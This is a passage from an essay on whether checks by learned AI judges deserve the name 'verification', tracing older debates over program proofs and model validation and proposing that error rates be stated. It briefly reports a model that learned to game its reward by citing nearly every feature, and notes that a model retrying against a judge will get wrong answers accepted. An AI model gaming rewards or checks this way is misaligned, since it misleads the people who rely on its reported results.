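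Yin acknowledges that the levels don't measure accuracy. NeMo's input check stopped both kinds of attack in all 30 runs of each, despite its L0 grade. In the mathematics experiment, a system with L2 and L3 checks solved 13 to 16 of 20 problems, while the same language model alone solved all 20. Yin attributes the lower scores mainly to how the model split problems into parts, since a checker can correctly approve the answer to the wrong subproblem.

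The scale is one author's proposal, and Yin hasn't yet tested it with independent human raters. Language models that applied the final instructions agreed well with one another (0.77 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but less well with Yin (0.43 to 0.55). By Yin's own rule, agreement among language models isn't independent evidence that the grades are right, and Yin treats it only as a sign that others can repeat the procedure. Yin also surveyed 17 published papers and gave 12 a level, but relied on the abstracts alone for 11 of the 17.

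## Should usefulness decide what is called verification?

Since the existing definitions disagree about learned judges, one way to settle the matter is to ask which checks actually help people. The argument would go like this:

1. Nobody can formally prove that most AI outputs are correct.
2. Where a formal proof is possible, its guarantee depends on conditions that people have to judge informally.
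3. A judge with measured error rates helps people make better decisions.
4. A word for checking should apply to whatever helps people make better decisions.

If all four premises are true, a judge with measured error rates verifies outputs.

This argument is a reconstruction from premises that different people have defended, often for other purposes. Hatfield-Dodds supports the first two in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, and De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) made similar points about ordinary software in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. Kwok and colleagues' results support the third, since letting a judge choose among several attempts raised success rates on agent tasks. Rykiel's *Testing ecological models* (1996) comes closest to the fourth, but it is about the word "validation".

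The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. The first two show only that proofs are often unavailable and always conditional. If a hospital has no scanner, a doctor's examination may be the best check it can offer, but that doesn't make the examination a scan.

### Proofs that nobody reads

In 1979 De Millo and colleagues predicted that attempts to prove programs correct would fail. Their argument starts from how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. A mathematician explains a proof to colleagues, circulates a draft and submits it to referees. Readers then restate the proof in their own terms, generalise it and use it in other work, and their confidence grows if nothing goes wrong. Publication alone is weak evidence that a proof is correct. Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before Heawood found a fatal flaw in it. In another case, American and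 Japanese groups announced contradictory results, and neither could find the mistake in the other's proof.

De Millo and colleagues argued that proofs about programs can't go through this process because they are long and dull and nobody will read them. They imagined a programmer who gives 300 lines of code to an automatic checker and gets back a 20,000-line proof with the message "VERIFIED". The programmer would still not know how reliable the program is, or what it does outside the conditions the proof covers. They also feared that such a message would make people careless. The designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verified programs, had made no special provision for handling errors because they expected somebody to verify every program.

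De Millo and colleagues wanted programmers to aim for reliability rather than formal proof, as bridge engineers do. This is close in spirit to the argument from usefulness, but they never proposed calling reliable programs "verified". They kept that word for formal proofs, which they thought people should care less about.

Most of the readers whose letters appeared in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (Pomerantz, Glazer and others, 1979) agreed with the article. Richard Hill, who worked on statistical software, wrote that he would rather have a program with two bugs now than a perfect one next year.

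Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist, disagreed. In a *Letter to the Editor* (1979), he argued that a theorem either follows from the axioms or doesn't, and that nobody can decide the matter "by a general election". He compared a program without any argument for its correctness to a conjecture, something people merely think may be true. He wanted authors who publish programs to convince their readers, as mathematicians do, but did not ask for machine-checked proofs. In a later note, Lamport explains that the letter was really a complaint about the journal's rules for publishing algorithms, which covered the layout of the code and the comments but not whether the algorithm worked. He also accuses De Millo and colleagues of offering a false choice between sensible engineering without verification and an unrealistic kind of verification that only its most naive supporters wanted.

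The two sides were partly answering different questions. De Millo and colleagues asked what makes people confident in a theorem, while Lamport asked what makes it correct. The difference affects what "verified" means. If expert acceptance were enough, Kempe's proof would have been verified for eleven years and then ceased to be, although nothing in it had changed. It is more natural to say that people wrongly thought they had verified it.

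### What proof assistants changed

The most detailed reply came from W. D. Maurer, in the same set of letters. Maurer pointed out that people trust the machine code a compiler produces even though nobody reads it, and hoped they would come to trust proof software in the same way. Maurer added that a proof could use earlier theorems without repeating their proofs, and that a small change to a program would leave most of its proof intact.

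Thirty years later, in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009) could cite machine-checked proofs about computer hardware, optimising compilers and parts of operating systems. Proof assistants had also checked several major theorems, including the four-colour theorem. Meanwhile, reading was no longer enough to check every proof. Referees spent three years on Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. They believed it was correct but could not check all of it because it relied on so much computation. Hales then started a project to check it formally.

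The Riemann hypothesis is an even clearer example. De Millo and colleagues mention that in 1945 Rademacher mistakenly believed he had settled it, and that Time magazine announced the result. In 2026 the Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge's 17 million lines within a day, before anyone had mastered the argument.

| Objection from 1979 | Where it stands in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Formal proofs of serious theorems would be impossibly long | Answered: checkers have accepted a proof with 17 million lines |
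| Nobody will believe a proof that nobody can read | Answered as far as correctness goes, though mathematicians still want explanations |
| No real program will ever pass | Answered for some programs, including compilers and a compression library, but most software has no such proof |
| Any change to a program means starting again | Largely answered: unchanged parts can keep their proofs, and software can recheck the whole |
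| The step from what people want to a formal statement is informal | Still true: most known failures of formal checks come from wrong statements |
| A proof doesn't show what happens outside its conditions | Still true: the compression library crashed on a ZIP file that no theorem covered |

Joshua Turner, another letter writer, explained the fifth objection by pointing out that a machine-readable specification is much like a program, so its author can make the same mistakes. A checker can show that the program and the specification agree, but not that either does what people wanted. Maurer accepted this and divided correctness into two parts. People can prove that a program meets its specification, but they can't prove that the specification is what users want. A verified program might still send somebody a cheque for $0.00 if the specification didn't rule it out.

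Much of the social process that De Millo and colleagues described has therefore moved from the proof to the statement. Five physicists judged whether the formal theorem in OpenAI's Yang–Mills result matched the problem. Peter Woit disagreed with them, but neither side had to doubt the proof.

### Can a proof guarantee a machine?

Fetzer (1988), in *Program verification*, raised a different objection. An algorithm is an abstract procedure, so people can prove things about it, as they do about numbers. A program running on a computer is part of a physical process, and a proof can't rule out a faulty chip. Fetzer concluded that, even in theory, proof is not a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance.

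Ten researchers, including Ardis and Basili, replied to Fetzer's article in *Editorial Process Verification* (1989). They called it "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and complained that it cited nobody who had promised an absolute guarantee. Fetzer answered that Hoare and Dijkstra, two founders of the field, had promised one. Hoare had written that people can, in principle, work out all the consequences of running a program by pure deduction from its text. But according to the mathematician Richard Dudley, critics of verification quoted Hoare selectively. Hoare's sentence included the condition "in any given environment", and in a later article he followed similar claims by admitting that all the actual evidence was against them.

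In the same reply, Fetzer distinguished "absolute" verification, which is conclusive but applies only to abstract things, from "relative" verification, which applies to physical systems but is never conclusive. This was an early attempt to solve the problem by qualifying the word "verification".

The logician Jon Barwise thought that both sides had confused a mathematical model with the thing it describes, a mistake that *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (Barwise 1989) calls the Fallacy of Identification. A proof applies to the model, and people can learn about the real machine from it only to the extent that the model fits. The same is true of all applied mathematics, and engineers still use mathematics to design bridges. Models fit computers unusually well because people built computers and know how they work. The fit is much worse for a whole system that includes its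 users and surroundings, such as air traffic control, where events may occur that the designers never imagined. Barwise therefore distinguished the correctness of a program from the correctness of a computer system.

Fetzer's objection applies more to AI-written programs than to proved theorems, because users want a program to work on a real computer. The Lean version of zlib, for example, had a proof but still relied on a runtime with a memory bug. A hardware fault can't make a proved theorem false. It could make the proof checker give a wrong verdict, but running several checkers on different machines can make this very unlikely.

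The second premise is therefore true, but it doesn't make proofs and judges equivalent. If all the conditions of a proof hold (the statement is right, the axioms are true and the checker works), the proved output is correct. Even when all the conditions of a judge's test hold (the new answers come from the same source as the tested ones, and nobody has searched for the judge's weak spots), the judge will still accept some wrong answers, at roughly the rate measured in the test.

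### The same dispute about models of nature

Earth scientists argued over the same word in the 1990s. They often used "verified" to describe computer models that predicted, for example, how radioactive waste would spread from a storage site. In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) objected that the word, which comes from the Latin for "true", implies that somebody has shown the model to be true and that officials can rely on it when they make decisions. Only closed systems such as mathematical proofs can meet this standard, because nothing outside them can affect the result.

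Oreskes and colleagues criticised a practice that closely resembles the testing of a learned judge. Hydrologists adjusted a model until it matched one part of their data, compared its predictions with the rest, and called it verified if the two agreed. Oreskes and colleagues argued that agreement can't show that a model is right, because two errors may cancel out, several models may fit the same data, and conditions may change. They cite a review of five such models, none of which had predicted the future accurately.

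They proposed the more modest terms "bench-marking" for comparing a program's results with a known mathematical solution, and "confirmation", which comes in degrees, for agreement with observations. They also wanted scientists to describe a model's performance as excellent, good, fair or poor, because "verified" implies a yes-or-no answer and encourages people to claim success.

Rykiel defended the practical view. In Rykiel's definition, a model is validated if it meets stated performance requirements for its intended use. This doesn't make the model true or even the best one available. The modeller has to state three things:

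- the purpose of the model
- the criteria it must meet
- the context in which it will operate

A model of the vegetation on Mount St Helens might be valid as long as the volcano stays quiet. After an eruption, somebody would have to validate it again, although it would still be valid for quiet conditions.

Rykiel also doubted that new words would help. Dictionaries list "confirm" as a synonym of "verify" and "validate", so "confirmation" is no more modest a term. Scientists give many ordinary words a technical meaning, and Rykiel thought they should explain these meanings to the public instead of replacing the words.

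Rykiel seems half right on this last point. "Confirmation" sounds almost as strong as "verification", but a performance figure doesn't have that problem. Rykiel recommends giving general audiences performance measures instead of simply declaring a model valid.

Rykiel's scheme only partly supports the argument from usefulness, because it applies the practical standard only to "validation". Rykiel reserves "verification" for the narrower task of showing that the computer code correctly implements the model's logic. Under this scheme, AI developers could say they had validated a judge for a particular job, such as choosing among several attempts at a coding task, but they would have no reason to say that the judge had verified the attempt it chose.

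Developers can measure a learned judge's errors on some tasks far better than hydrologists could measure the errors of their waste-site models. It often takes only minutes to find out whether a program works, but nobody can wait thousands of years to see where the waste went. This advantage disappears for open research problems, which have no known answers to check the judge against.

### The dispute about AI

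Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a library that about a million developers use to test programs on randomly generated inputs. The talk describes four levels: the properties people want, the specification, the program that implements it, and reality. Something can go wrong between any two of them. Hatfield-Dodds criticises three hopes people have for formal methods in AI safety.

The first is to prove things about a model's weights. Hatfield-Dodds considers this hopeless because even a small model has billions of them, far more than the tools can usefully handle. Treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact would simplify the proof but make the result irrelevant.

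The second is to prove that an AI system is safe according to a mathematical model of the world. Somebody would still have to show that the model matches the world. One proposal would require proof that the DNA made by synthesis machines is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

The third is to have AI write formally verified software instead of building AI systems with general abilities. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of such software but doesn't think it can replace work on AI safety, because machine learning will remain better at many tasks and a tool that only recommends actions becomes an agent as soon as somebody adds a short program to carry them out.

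These are good reasons to doubt that proofs can make AI systems safe in general, but they are weaker evidence for the first premise, which concerns outputs. Nobody needs to understand a model's weights to check a theorem or a sorting program it wrote, and Hatfield-Dodds supports formal checks as one method among several. The first premise is still true of most things people ask models for, such as medical advice or a summary of a meeting, because nobody has a precise definition of a correct answer. It is becoming less true of mathematics and some kinds of software as models get better at writing proofs.

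Some people deny that a second model's opinion is verification. The second model may misread the same source or share the first one's assumptions, so the two can agree and both be wrong. Kohli's finding that nine judges were worth about two independent votes supports this worry.

Floyd, in *Most Verification Is Just Bigger Classification*, a commentary from 2026, bases the distinction on what a check produces. A classifier returns a label and perhaps a confidence score. A verifier returns something that other people can inspect, such as a record of each step or a report of what it covered. Floyd suggests three questions for any check:

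- Can somebody else repeat it exactly?
- Can people trace a failure to a particular component?
- Can its users state a limit on what it misses?

The central idea is sensible, but the questions don't separate judges from proof checkers as clearly as Floyd suggests. A judge with fixed weights and a saved input may give the same score every time, and a good test gives a limit on how many wrong answers the judge accepts. Some judges also return something people can inspect. For instance, when GPT-5.5 called a set of clinical rules unsafe, it gave an example that anyone could run.

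Floyd also argues that a detailed record is harder to game than a single score, but that isn't true of every record. In Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment, the model learned to cite nearly every feature in its detailed explanations because the reward didn't penalize citing irrelevant ones. A record protects users only if someone checks it against a rule that wrong records can't satisfy.

### Useful to whom?

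Taken literally, the fourth premise is very easy to satisfy. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and a judge accepts 55% of the correct ones and 45% of the wrong ones. Then 55% of the accepted answers are correct, a small improvement on 50%. Few people would call those answers verified.

The best reply uses Rykiel's standard: the judge must be good enough for a stated purpose. A short calculation shows what that means. Suppose that acting on a correct answer gains 1, acting on a wrong one loses *k*, and ignoring an answer gains nothing. As before, *p* is the share of answers that are correct, and the judge accepts a share *t* of the correct ones and *f* of the wrong ones. The verdict should affect what the user does only if

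*p*(1 − *t*) ÷ ((1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)) < *k* < *pt* ÷ ((1 − *p*)*f*).

Below the lower limit, wrong answers do so little harm that the user should act even on answers the judge rejects. Above the upper limit, wrong answers do so much harm that the user shouldn't act even on answers the judge accepts. The user can skip the judge in both cases.

With *p* = 0.8, *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, the limits are about 0.44 and 36. This judge would help somebody for whom a wrong answer does about as much harm as a correct one does good. It wouldn't help a doctor for whom the harm is 50 times the good, even though 97% of the answers it accepts are correct.

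The formula also applies to proof checkers, which creates a problem for the fourth premise. Take a sound checker that rejects half of the correct answers because their proofs are missing or broken. Its *f* is zero, so there is no upper limit, but at *p* = 0.8 the lower limit is 2. A user with *k* = 1 should act on every answer, including the rejected ones, so the checker is useless to them. If usefulness decided what counts as verification, a valid machine-checked proof would verify nothing for this user, even though the proof is just as good for them as for anyone else.

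If a check only has to be useful to somebody, the judge that barely beats chance qualifies again, because it helps anyone whose *k* is between about 0.82 and 1.22. A usefulness requirement therefore excludes some proofs or includes some very poor judges, depending on whose decisions count.

### Different jobs and different outputs

A judge can also be useful for one job and harmful for another. In Iyengar's study, filtering a coding agent's single attempts through a judge lowered the agent's success rate. Malik and colleagues found that reward models' benchmark scores predicted how well the models selected answers but were poor predictors of how well they worked in training. The third premise is therefore true only of particular judges in particular jobs.

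Many useful descriptions depend on a purpose, so that dependence isn't a serious problem by itself. A rope may be strong enough to hold a boat but not a ship, so a careful seller states the load it can hold. Similarly, a developer could say that a judge is suitable for ranking attempts. Problems arise when people leave out the purpose, as when they call an answer "verified" without saying what for.

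Changes in the outputs are harder to deal with. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, accepted a much larger share of a strong model's wrong answers than of a weak model's. If somebody replaced the weak model with the strong one, the same judge could lose most of its value. Users might not notice, because they would still see accepted answers and would need correct labels to measure the new error rate.

Rykiel would respond by validating the judge again whenever the context changes. Defenders of learned judges can add that formal checks also need repeating sometimes, for example after the kernel bugs of summer 2026. But after a kernel bug, people can simply recheck the same proofs, whereas after a change of model, testers have to collect new answers and find out by some other method which ones are correct.

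### What readers expect from the word

People who read that an answer is "verified" probably think somebody has established that this particular answer is correct. A judge's error rate describes a group of answers and doesn't establish that any one of them is correct. In the earlier example, the model is right once in a hundred attempts, and only about 8% of the answers the judge accepts are correct. The judge is still very useful, because somebody looking for a correct answer now has to examine about 12 candidates on average instead of 100. But if a website marked every accepted answer "verified", about 92% of the marked answers would be wrong.

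Defenders can reply that readers learn technical meanings. Machine-learning researchers know that a "verifier" can be wrong, just as statisticians know that a "significant" result can be unimportant. This reply works within a profession, but less well when the word appears in a product or a news report, where most readers have never seen the definition. Rykiel, like Oreskes and colleagues, argued about such readers largely from dictionaries. An experiment asking people how likely a "verified" answer is to be correct would be better evidence.

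Defenders' second and stronger reply is that the word "verification" misleads people about formal proofs too. In the late 1980s, people claimed that the design of VIPER, a British microprocessor meant for uses such as aircraft and nuclear reactors, had been proven correct. Researchers had proved that some levels of its specification agreed with each other, but they never completed the verification. The "VERIFIED" message that De Millo and colleagues imagined has the same fault, because it leaves out what was proved.

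This reply is right about proofs, but it is a reason to ask everyone who uses the word "verification" to state what they checked, not to extend the word to learned judges.

### Adding the missing information

A natural compromise is to let people use "verified" for both kinds of check if they state the standard they used, the error rates and the outputs on which they measured those rates. This combines several older ideas. Fetzer separated absolute from relative verification, Barwise separated programs from whole systems, and Rykiel asked for a purpose, criteria and a context.

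For a sorting program with a proof, the statement might read:

> Verified: Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted a proof that the output is in order and contains the same numbers as the input. The proof uses only Lean's standard axioms and doesn't cover running time.

For a mathematical proof that a learned judge has read, it might read:

> Verified: GPT-OSS-120B compared this proof with a reference proof and accepted it. In a test on 1,000 olympiad-style proofs, it accepted 18% of the bad ones and rejected 11% of the good ones.

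The second statement addresses several of the objections. Readers can see that the judge is much better than chance but still makes many mistakes. If their problem comes from university algebra instead of an olympiad, they can see that the test may not apply.

But the three items do not tell a reader of the second statement how likely the proof is to be correct, because that also depends on how often the proof's author is right. If the author is a model that gets 80% of such problems right, about 95% of the accepted proofs are correct. If it gets 20% right, only about 55% are, yet the statement would be the same. The statement should therefore also give the share of accepted answers from the same model that turned out to be correct. It should also give the number of attempts and say whether anyone trained the model against this judge, because a model that keeps trying until the judge accepts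 will eventually get a wrong answer accepted.

The statement for the formal check is also incomplete, because it omits whether a person has compared the specification with what the user wanted. If a language model wrote the specification and nobody read it, readers need to know that.

Qualifications also tend to get lost. Oreskes and colleagues quote a group of waste researchers who admitted that nobody can ever validate a model, but kept the word "validation" and redefined it as building confidence in models. A long statement about a learned judge could easily lose its qualifications too, as it is shortened first to a summary and then to a green check mark.

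This suggests a simpler solution for learned judges, which is to name the judge and leave out the word "verified" when reporting individual answers. Adding the word to a complete statement, such as "GPT-OSS-120B accepted this proof" followed by the figures, gives readers no new information. If the statement is incomplete, the word encourages them to be more confident than the test supports.

The qualified term is still useful where a contract or standard already requires "verification", because people can't choose another word. Under the common engineering definition, they have to state the requirement and the evidence anyway. Machine-learning researchers are also unlikely to stop calling their trained scorers "verifiers". That does little harm in a paper that reports how often the scorer is wrong, but a product that marks a single answer "verified" usually doesn't give users that error rate.
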